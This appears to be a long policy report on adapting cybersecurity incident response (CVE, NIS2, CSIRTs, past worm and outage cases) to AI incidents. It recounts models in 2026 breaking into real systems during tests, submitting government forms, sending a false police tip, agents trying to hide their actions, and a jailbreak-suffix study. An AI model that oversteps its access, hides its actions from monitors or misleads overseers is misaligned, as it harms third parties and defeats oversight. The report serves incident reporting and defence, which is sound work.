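CISA extended the contract at the last moment. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that the contract is worth $57.8 million and that the extension is for 11 months. Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, later insisted that there had been no funding problem, only a contract administration issue that CISA resolved before the contract lapsed. He may be right, but either way, a hospital in Spain or a software company in Korea had a day's notice and no say in the outcome.

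The catalogue never stopped, so the direct damage was small, but a loss of confidence showed within a day. Members of the CVE board announced a foundation to take over the programme, and The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reports that Luxembourg's response centre launched a decentralised numbering scheme. Backups are sensible, but if several catalogues gave the same flaw different numbers, defenders would again have to compare records to tell whether they were dealing with the same flaw.

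Some organisations changed supervisors instead. DIVD, a Dutch group that reports flaws to their owners, moved from MITRE to ENISA. Its *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA* argues that disclosure is "way too important to rely on just one organisation in one country". By August 2026 ENISA supervised twenty organisations that assign CVE numbers, eight of which it had taken over from MITRE, according to Bada's *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois* (2026). In early December ENISA reached the programme's top administrative tier, previously occupied only by CISA and MITRE. 商傳媒's *全球僅三家！歐盟網路安全局獲CVE最高管理權限* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes this as a move from American dominance to government by three parties.

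That slightly overstates the case, because sharing the administration of the CVE programme does not mean sharing its funding. CISA was still the sole sponsor when Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* covered ENISA's plans in April 2026. The funding does look safer than it did. Brumfield, in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry date, and that the programme appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. A proposal in Congress would write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*), but officials have warned Congress that rigid rules could make the programme less able to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer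 look from Congress*).

The CVE programme needs to adapt because AI now finds flaws faster than people did. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, counts more than 67,000 new CVE records by mid-September 2026. CISA has proposed changes to the programme's governance, membership, data systems and records.

The lesson for AI incidents is that a shared catalogue can start small, with one host and one funder, and still become something everybody needs. It should have a second funder in place before that happens.

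### The European Union's layers

The EU has added legal duties to this voluntary network. NIS2, a 2022 directive, covers operators in important sectors, including energy companies, hospitals, ports and cloud providers. The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of hardware and software. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other rules, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes. The manufacturers' deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance.

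| | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operators of important services | Manufacturers of products with digital elements |
| What they report | A significant incident | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security |
| To whom | The national CSIRT or authority | The coordinating national CSIRT and ENISA, at the same time |
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
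| Fuller notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | One month after the notification | 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited flaw; one month for a severe incident |

The staggered deadlines let a company send a warning before it understands what happened. Under NIS2, the company need only say in its first message whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. It sends its assessment of severity later. The CSIRT should reply within 24 hours where possible, and the company can expect advice.

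If the port in country B and the cloud provider in country C were both in the EU, NIS2 would help them. The port would warn its national CSIRT, which would tell the CSIRT in country C, and that team would know how to reach the cloud provider. They could do all this in the first hour, but the law allows the port up to 24 hours to send its first warning.

Two EU networks connect the national bodies. The CSIRTs network handles technical work such as comparing traces of an attack. ENISA's *Another step forward towards responsible vulnerability disclosure in Europe* lists the network's members as the CSIRTs that member states appoint and CERT-EU, which serves the EU's own institutions. EU-CyCLONe brings together the national officials who manage cyber crises. It deals with incidents that exceed one country's capacity to respond or that significantly affect at least two countries, and it prepares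 a shared assessment of the situation for political leaders. Neither network can take over a member state's response.

Separating these jobs keeps engineers from spending a crisis briefing ministers. It also adds another layer of contacts to maintain, when European companies already complain about how many people they have to tell. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's guide *CRA reporting obligations* points out that one manufacturer may fall under both of these laws as well as the rules on financial services and personal data. The thresholds and recipients differ, and the deadlines are less similar than they look.

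ENISA's Single Reporting Platform (SRP) reduces the reporting burden by letting a manufacturer file its Cyber Resilience Act report once, with the report going to the national CSIRT and ENISA together. This is a good model for AI reports, but the platform's own security is very important because a store of flaws that manufacturers have not yet fixed would be very useful to attackers.

These laws fit a faulty AI agent less well than they fit a hacker. ComplexDiscovery quotes the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of an exploited flaw, which requires reliable evidence that "a malicious actor" has used it. There was no malicious actor at the port, so the agent's maker might have nothing to report. The port's duty under NIS2 would still apply, because it depends on the disruption.

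### Contacts for diplomats and police

Outside the EU, two directories give governments somebody to call.

The United Nations opened its global directory of points of contact in May 2024. Each state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. More than 100 states have joined, and UN staff send regular test messages to check that the contacts respond. Joining is voluntary. The directory's main attraction is that it includes states that would never admit one another to their trusted circles, so a government that suspects a rival of an attack can ask about it before retaliating. But the contact who answers has no duty to investigate or to switch off a server.

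The other directory belongs to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty with around 80 parties. Article 35 requires each party to keep a contact available at all times to help with criminal investigations. The contact's most useful power is to get data preserved quickly. A country can ask another to stop a provider from deleting records, and the provider must then keep them for at least 60 days while the slower formal request goes through.

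Because the scrambled bookings looked like a crime, country B's police could have used the convention on the night of the incident to ask country C to preserve the server's logs before the freight company wiped them. The convention would not have stopped the agent, because preserving a server's records does not suspend the server. If investigators later concluded that nobody had committed a crime, country B might lose its legal basis for requesting further help.

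Russia and China are not parties to the Budapest Convention. A newer UN convention against cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It provides for a similar 24-hour network and could eventually cover more countries.

### Three emergencies

Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers, began spreading in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Each infected computer checked 250 newly generated web addresses a day for instructions, so the worm's makers could command all of the computers by controlling just one of those addresses.

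Security researchers worked out how the Conficker worm generated the addresses. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that run Internet addresses then formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered the addresses before the criminals could. A later version generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 countries' domains, and the group persuaded the national registries to block them. The volunteers and companies had hardly any legal authority, and it took them months to contain the worm worldwide.

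The international group that responded to the Conficker worm couldn't clean the infected computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. It also compared countries and found no visible effect from the national centres that some governments had set up to help people clean their computers, which suggests that creating a national office isn't enough to solve the problem of repair.

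WannaCry was much faster. This ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment, struck on 12 May 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Victims noticed immediately because a ransom note filled their screens. That afternoon a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address he had found in the program's code. This stopped the spread of any copy that could reach the address, though he had not known that it would.

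Microsoft had released the relevant patch two months earlier. Many organisations had not installed it, including parts of England's National Health Service, where the attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts. The UK's National Audit Office found that the health department had a response plan but had not tested it locally. Hospitals did not know who was in charge. Some reported the attack to the police and others to various health bodies. The health service ended its emergency response after a week.

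The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 may be the best comparison for a faulty AI system because it involved no attacker. The security company sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airports around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the affected machines could not start properly, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

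| | Conficker (2008) | WannaCry (2017) | CrowdStrike (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detected it | Security researchers, within days | Victims, within hours | Customers and the company, within about an hour |
| Who contained it | Companies, researchers and address registries, over months | One researcher, the same day | The company, in 78 minutes |
| Who repaired the damage | Each computer's owner; unfinished after six years | Each victim; about a week for the emergency phase in England's health service | Customers, with the company's help; nearly complete after ten days |

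National CSIRTs did not detect or contain any of the three incidents on their own. They passed on warnings and advice, which helps most when thousands of organisations need the same instructions. Containment was fast when somebody controlled the one address or update server that all the copies depended on, but repair was slow because every owner had to act.

### Sanctions, rivals and machines nobody patches

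A network of trust can also exclude people. FIRST is an American non-profit, so it must follow US law. In 2019 it suspended the Chinese company Huawei after the United States restricted exports to it. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it suspended its members from Russia and Belarus. Both decisions had understandable reasons, but a worm that starts in Moscow can still reach Berlin, and responders in the two cities now have fewer ways to share information. A forum for AI incidents would face the same problem whether it admitted Chinese developers or excluded them.

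Governments also want knowledge of software flaws for their own use. WannaCry spread with a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and kept secret until somebody leaked it. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a dangerous flaw in software used worldwide, and reported it to the software's developers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not told it promptly. Engineers in this position have to weigh their duty to developers abroad against their employer's relationship with its government.

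However well national and global teams cooperate, someone still has to install the patches. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took over three months to patch critical systems. Attackers are also using AI to exploit new flaws sooner. The US government has announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate the response to the large number of flaws being discovered. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say the government's promises were overblown but the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. That help would be useful because few organisations can fix everything.

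### What carries over to AI

AI responders could adopt much of this now. The Traffic Light Protocol works for warnings about AI models as well as for warnings about worms. Reporting privately before publication makes sense whenever publication would help attackers. The LeftoverLocals case suggests that the existing process can handle flaws in the chips and software that models run on.

Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. A software patch replaces a known piece of faulty code, and the manufacturer can test whether the fault has gone. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and engineers may be unable to identify which ones cause a flaw. They can retrain the model or filter its answers, but the same behaviour may return when a user words the request differently.

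*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides an early example. The researchers built strings of apparent nonsense that made models answer harmful requests. Strings developed on small, freely available models also worked on chatbots from several leading companies. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, as good practice requires. The companies could block those strings, but the method could generate new ones. Coordinated disclosure assumes that a repair will be ready by the publication date, but nobody had one in this case.

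Developers who host their own models can change them without waiting for users to install an update, whereas Microsoft in 2017 needed hospitals to install its patch. A fix for an AI incident may therefore reach users very quickly, even when it is uncertain whether the fix will work. This makes temporary measures, such as restricting a risky function while engineers work on a better fix, more important than they are for ordinary software.

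Carnegie Mellon, the home of the first CERT, also set up one of the first response teams for AI. Its Software Engineering Institute announced the AI Security Incident Response Team in November 2023 to study and coordinate responses to flaws and attacks involving AI systems. The team can draw on CERT/CC's contacts and 35 years of practice in disclosure, which a new organisation would need a long time to build. But because it focuses on security, it might reasonably consider a case like the port's outside its remit, since the agent was doing its job badly with no attacker involved.

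The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre through which companies and agencies would share warnings about threats to AI. There seems to be real demand for such sharing. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important priority for AI security, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Those experts came mainly from AI and security, so they were likely to value this sort of work, but they would also have to do the sharing themselves.

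Another option is to extend countries' existing teams to cover AI incidents. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, encourages and helps countries to set up national response teams. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, point out that the ITU's resolutions on these teams mainly address cyber threats and leave out failures specific to AI. An AI spam filter that blocks legitimate calls, for instance, is not a security breach. Agarwal and Nene find the same gap in India's rules and propose that the government put an existing body in charge of reports about AI failures in telecommunications.

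The proposal covers one sector in one country, but the reasoning applies more widely. Most countries have no general AI law and will not build a separate AI response centre soon, but many already have a CSIRT that answers calls at night. The ITU could add AI failures to its training and exercises at modest cost. However, AI could become a neglected extra duty, like chemical and radiation events under the International Health Regulations. A CSIRT would need at least one person who understands how models fail, and out-of-hours phone numbers for the large AI developers and cloud providers.

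## Who can detect an AI incident?

A national response team can only respond to an incident that somebody has noticed. In several AI incidents of 2026, the affected organisation saw nothing unusual, and the developer had the evidence for weeks or months before looking at it.

### Twenty visa applications

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In 2026 Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed one visa application in May and 19 more in August, all incomplete.

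Anthropic discovered this in late September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) attributes the discovery to an internal review of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report that Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October, and that the department had processed none of the visa applications. Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the next day without naming the agencies involved, partly at their request.

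The State Department had all 20 applications in its own system. But an incomplete form looks much the same whether a person or a program left it unfinished, and no harm followed that might have prompted someone to check. The delay still mattered, because if Anthropic had noticed the application in May, it could have prevented the 19 in August.

Anthropic's test logs also contained a false murder tip. On 18 July, a Claude model carrying out example tasks on random web pages invented an eyewitness account of an unsolved homicide and sent it to the Philadelphia police. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification email went to spam and that neither the police nor Anthropic knew of the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the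 police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

### Gemini and the three companies

In May 2026 Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several developers. The exercise's target was a fictional company that happened to have the same name as a real one.

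*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that the labs concerned heard about the problem in late July. The spokesperson also confirmed that the same security issues had led to similar incidents with other labs' models.

The timing suggests that somebody found the Gemini break-ins by reviewing old tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, in what became known as the Hugging Face case. According to The Decoder, Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) a week later. The Gemini break-ins had gone unnoticed for two to three months if Irregular or a lab found them during the same round of checks.

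Google says it contacted the three companies, and Sabin mentions no earlier complaint from any of them. The public found out on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story and Google confirmed it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) puts the delay in telling the public at nearly two months, which fits the late-July notice, and notes that Google commented publicly only when the newspaper asked it to. The delay was about four months if counted from the break-ins.

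Irregular says Gemini should not have been able to get online during the exercise. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the labs and Irregular didn't fully agree on testing procedures and safeguards. In such an arrangement, each side can easily assume the other is watching.

### What developers miss

A developer that hosts its own model can record everything the model reads and writes during training, testing and customer use. No other party has evidence this good, but it is difficult to find a single incident among hundreds of millions of records.

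Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January.

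Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from training. A first filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The visa applications, which Anthropic considers much less severe, still came to light only in late September.

The fourth break-in might have stayed hidden longer if nobody outside the developer had asked for the transcripts. This is a decent argument for outside review even when the developer is searching in good faith.

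It would be worse if agents could tamper with the records, but so far they don't seem to have managed it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that clearly went against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and tried to hide something, but it never took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs. However, a catalogue can only include incidents that somebody discovered. Matias and Zhang (2026) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this.

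Developers can also miss misuse by people they have given access to. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling companies were using its models for work they had not been assigned. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access had been open for several weeks, and that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it.

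| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Claude break-in | January 2026 | Anthropic, from transcripts its first search had missed | About seven months |
| First visa application | May 2026 | Anthropic, in a transcript review | Over four months |
| Gemini break-ins | May 2026 | Irregular or a lab, probably in a check of old tests | Two to three months |
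| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, in its test logs | 72 days |
| Contractors' use of models | Spring 2026 | An outsider, who tipped off Anthropic | Several weeks |

Most of these cases come from testing, where developers have good records and few privacy worries. Detection in everyday use may well be slower.

### What everyone else can see

The business that deploys an agent knows what the agent was supposed to do, which even the developer may not know. In the port example, the developer's records show an agent logging in to a scheduling system, which is normal for an agent. Anyone at the freight company who read the log could tell at once that the password belonged to somebody else's employee. But the staff are more likely to look at the result in the morning, when they would see a confirmed berth.

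Many deployers will have no one to read logs. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments.

A government institute can detect incidents in the tests it runs itself. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings on 4 August. It could detect these actions because it had the transcripts, which it doesn't have when a bank or a shipping company uses the same model.

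Victims have their own network traffic and server records. These work well for detecting incidents when the damage is obvious, as at the port, where the cranes stopped, but badly when an agent copies a file or fills in a form and leaves everything running.

Public collections of incidents depend on all of these people. The OECD's monitor takes its cases from news reports. The AI Incident Database accepts a wider range, including alleged but unproven harms. Gomez and colleagues note that later work added labels for how certain it is that AI was the cause. Researchers can use both collections to see which failures keep recurring. Neither could have provided the first warning about the visa applications, because no journalist knew about them before October. Incidents in countries with few technology reporters are also less likely to appear in either.

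### Tracing an incident to an AI agent

The Philadelphia police had the complete text of the model's message, but they would have had trouble telling that a model wrote it. The message began, "I may have information regarding this case", and read like a note from a cautious witness.

A hacked company has even less information. Its engineers might see hundreds of quick login attempts from a rented server, but human hackers also rent servers and automate their work. If the engineers suspect an AI agent, they still have to find out whose it is. The server's address identifies only the cloud provider, which may refuse to say which customer was using the server.

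They also need to know whether anyone told the agent to do it. In October 2026 three US agencies, including NIST and CISA, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance uses the term "control incident" for cases where an agent does something serious that nobody told it to do and so undermines the limits its operator has set. An agent that follows an attacker's planted instructions falls outside the core of this definition. The traffic reaching the victim's server is the same in both cases, so the victim can't tell which occurred without the agent's instructions and logs.

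A developer can trace an incident to its victim much more easily than the victim can trace it to the developer. Anthropic saw in a transcript which website its model had visited and told the owner. OpenAI likewise discovered a breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal and then told the government.

Agent identification would give victims a better starting point. For example, every request an agent sends could carry a signed label with a number that the developer or deployer can look up. The label need not reveal the customer's name. The State Department could have set aside any visa application with such a label, and the port's engineers would have known on the first night that they were dealing with an agent and whom to call.

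Labels would work best for accidents, where the operator has no reason to hide. Criminals would remove them, so a missing label would not rule out an AI agent. An agent might also lose its label by logging in through an ordinary web page with a borrowed password, unless the server it runs on adds the label automatically. Labels help only if somebody at the receiving end checks for them.

Keeping logs would help with incidents that people discover late. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had no record of the first visa application or of the January break-in by the time anyone looked. With a 30-day limit, it would also have lost its record of the false police tip. Victims need to keep their logs for just as long, because investigators have to match the two sets. The US guidance also recommends logs that resist tampering, but it is voluntary and covers only training and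 testing.

Keeping all logs for a year intrudes on users' privacy, since the logs of a popular chatbot contain people's medical questions and marital problems. A reasonable compromise is to keep records of an agent's actions, such as logins and submitted forms, for much longer than the text of ordinary conversations.

### Harms that no single report reveals

Some harms are what Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions, meaning they are already happening across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. For example, a chatbot that makes a few vulnerable users more delusional does so over many weeks and conversations, and each conversation may look harmless.

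Gomez and colleagues cite figures published by two developers. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. Anthropic searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that relying on the model weakens a person's own judgement. It found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

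These numbers do not show how many people the chatbots harmed. Some of the 500,000 would have been ill anyway, and for any one person it is nearly impossible to tell whether the illness would have developed without the chatbot. When Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation criteria on a case like this, they could not answer that question from a single interaction. They had to treat many interactions as one cluster before the harm looked serious enough to escalate.

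Sexual deepfakes raise a similar problem at higher speed. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A woman who finds a fake picture of herself can report it, but she cannot know how many others there are.

Reporting rules built around single events work badly for ongoing harms. If any harm triggers a report, reports will be constant and officials will learn to ignore them, while a rule that requires a distinct event will never be triggered. Gomez and colleagues propose watching instead for abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. Banks already do something similar with fraud, where they expect a certain level of losses and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

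For a chatbot, the developer would measure how often signs of a given harm appear, agree with the regulator on a maximum acceptable rate, and report when the rate exceeds it. If the rate jumped in the week after a model update, the developer would suspect the update first. Gomez and colleagues found no AI framework that works this way yet.

The first step in their proposal is to agree on categories. OpenAI's risk factors and Anthropic's disempowerment potential overlap but are not the same, so nobody can add them up or say which company's product is doing worse.

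A tolerance that reacts only to changes won't flag a normal rate that is already too high. The developer also measures the rate, usually with an automated classifier, so a new version of the classifier can look like a change in users' health. A regulator would need to know when the method changed, and ideally be able to rerun the old one.

### Open-weight models

None of this monitoring works if the developer can't see how people use its model. Open-weight models have this problem because anyone can download them, run them on their own computers and modify them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer can't recall such a model after release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts that use is hard to monitor by then, and focuses on safeguards before release and on warning downstream users about risks.

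The deployer may not know much either. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it, and standard tests often failed to reveal the change.

Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including businesses that build or run products based on a model. That would catch accidents at honest companies, but it won't catch criminals. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released a worm like that, no developer would have a log of it, and the first evidence would come from infected computers.

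Detection then falls to victims and their national CSIRTs, much as it does with ordinary malware. A CSIRT that hears from 30 companies can see similarities that each of them would miss. Investigators can at least download a suspected open-weight model and try to reproduce what it did without asking anyone's permission. A poorer country may lack the staff and computers for that, and would need help from another country's AI safety institute.

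### What an international body could add

Evidence that is inconclusive in one country may be convincing when several countries combine their data. Suppose that clinics in a small country see an average of 35 patients a month whose mental health crisis involved a chatbot, and that a model update raises the true rate by a fifth, to 42. Chance alone typically moves a monthly count of 35 by about six (the square root of 35), so seven extra patients would not stand out. In ten such countries together, the expected count would rise from 350 to 420, while chance variation would be only about 19. The increase would be almost four times the usual variation, which is strong enough evidence that someone should contact the developer.

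The calculation only works if all ten countries use the same categories and count in the same way. A single developer could spot the change faster in its own data. The international count would be more useful for harms that involve several developers or open-weight models, and for checking what developers report.

Pooling reports would help with sudden incidents too. If ports in three countries each reported a scrambled schedule and the same server address, a coordinator could connect the cases within hours. In 1989, analysts studying the WANK worm took longer than that to realise they all had the same worm.

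An international body could also tell people where to look. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to start a review two days later, and other labs' incidents came to light soon afterwards. That happened because the news was public and the companies were paying attention. The international body could send such a warning to every developer, testing company and national focal point, and ask them to search their records for the same failure.

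An international body without access to developers' transcripts depends on what companies and countries report to it. In the visa case, the State Department had 20 unfinished forms and no reason to mention them to anyone until Anthropic read its own logs.

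## Whom must a developer tell, and how soon?

A developer that finds an incident in its own logs may be the only one who knows about it. In August 2026 the American company OpenAI knew that one of its models had broken into an Australian government website. It took about four weeks to tell the affected agency, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after that. None of the AI incident laws then in force required OpenAI to notify Australia.

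### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its products. According to the company's description, reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model's task was to use published statistics to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the statistics, so it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which the agency Services Australia runs for the national health insurance system. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and looked through source code, still searching for the number. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

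OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies. A model got configuration data and logs from the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system. Agents also tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The four bodies belong to three governments, one federal and two state, so notifying Australia meant notifying more than one government.

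The fullest account of what followed comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them by date. The steps dated 15 and 22 September come from the Guardian's reporting, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Times are Australian. In the United States, the break-in happened on 18 June.

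| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The model breaks into the Medicare portal |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident, which leads it to review earlier tests and training |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
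| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours later |
| 14 September | Staff start checking whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard |
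| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time |
| By 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |

### Who lost the time

The cyber coordinator learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. Nobody knew about it for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before anyone in Australia did, and it took another nine days for the news to reach the coordinator from elsewhere in the Australian government. OpenAI accounts for about 90% of the delay if the first 54 days are included, and about three quarters if they are not.

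The 54 days are the easiest to excuse, since OpenAI was searching records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It chose to wait the 29 days because, it says, it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It also says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The email was still inaccurate after a month of investigation. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the public statement less than three weeks later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A message in mid-August would have had gaps and mistakes too, but OpenAI could have warned that the facts might change, and the agency could have changed its passwords a month earlier. Until Services Australia fixed the flaw, anyone else who found it could have used it.

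Australia's nine days are harder to explain by any one decision. The inbox was a poor place for an urgent message. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk*, a public page for people who spot weaknesses in the agency's systems, directs anyone reporting a cyber-attack to a form on the Signals Directorate's website instead. OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability", although its model had already used the vulnerability to get in. The agency's staff then checked whether the flaw existed, as security teams normally do with a tip from a stranger. The check ran over a weekend and took until Tuesday. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in the email, and a phone call on Friday afternoon would probably have settled the question that day.

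The longest delay came after the facts were clear. The Signals Directorate knew on 15 September, but the coordinator and the Prime Minister's office did not hear for another four days. The tabled messages also show that Australian government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

Both sides had better channels. The Australian Signals Directorate had been following OpenAI's problems since July, when it published a description of the Hugging Face incident (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), so somebody there would have understood the email immediately. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, also met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. According to Marles, Altman did not bring it up.

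### The same dates under the health regulations

Under the International Health Regulations, national officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization. The table applies those limits to the Medicare case. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so its time starts then. The government's time starts when the email arrived, because a national focal point must be reachable at any hour.

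| Step | Due | Done | Late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI assesses its finding and tells Australia | 15 August | 10 September | 26 days |
| Services Australia assesses the email | 12 September | 15 September | 3 days |
| The agency tells the Signals Directorate | 13 September | 15 September | 2 days |
| The coordinator and the Prime Minister's office know | 13 September | 19 September | 6 days |

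Counting the government's time only from when someone read the email would shorten it by about a day and a half. Either way, an ordinary health ministry that performed like Services Australia would have exceeded the limit by a few days, while OpenAI exceeded it by almost four weeks.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had not agreed to any such rule and was dealing with an intrusion that seemed to be over. But it is also too lenient, because it leaves out the 54 days before the discovery.

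### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon said OpenAI would notify the relevant parties of a breach immediately and update them regularly. He said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches and would monitor new models more closely during training. It had also, he said, tightened network restrictions and introduced controls to block live internet access.

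Kwon told the inquiry that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". NIS2's staggered deadlines are based on the same idea. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, in Australia and elsewhere.

These changes are sensible, but "immediately" could mean right after the break-in, after a first suspicion, or after a lawyer has approved the wording. In mid-September, while its email was still moving through the Australian government, OpenAI had already announced an internal framework for faster incident reporting.

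On 6 October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had already known about its model's visa applications since late September, and it did not tell the State Department until 8 October. The cases aren't equivalent, because unfinished forms are much less serious than a break-in. Still, the delay suggests that a company can interpret "a matter of days" loosely when an incident is awkward, which is a good reason for a law to set a specific deadline.

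### What the laws require

Five sets of rules matter most. Two are parts of the EU's AI Act and three are laws of American states.

| Rule | Applies from | Who reports | To whom | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
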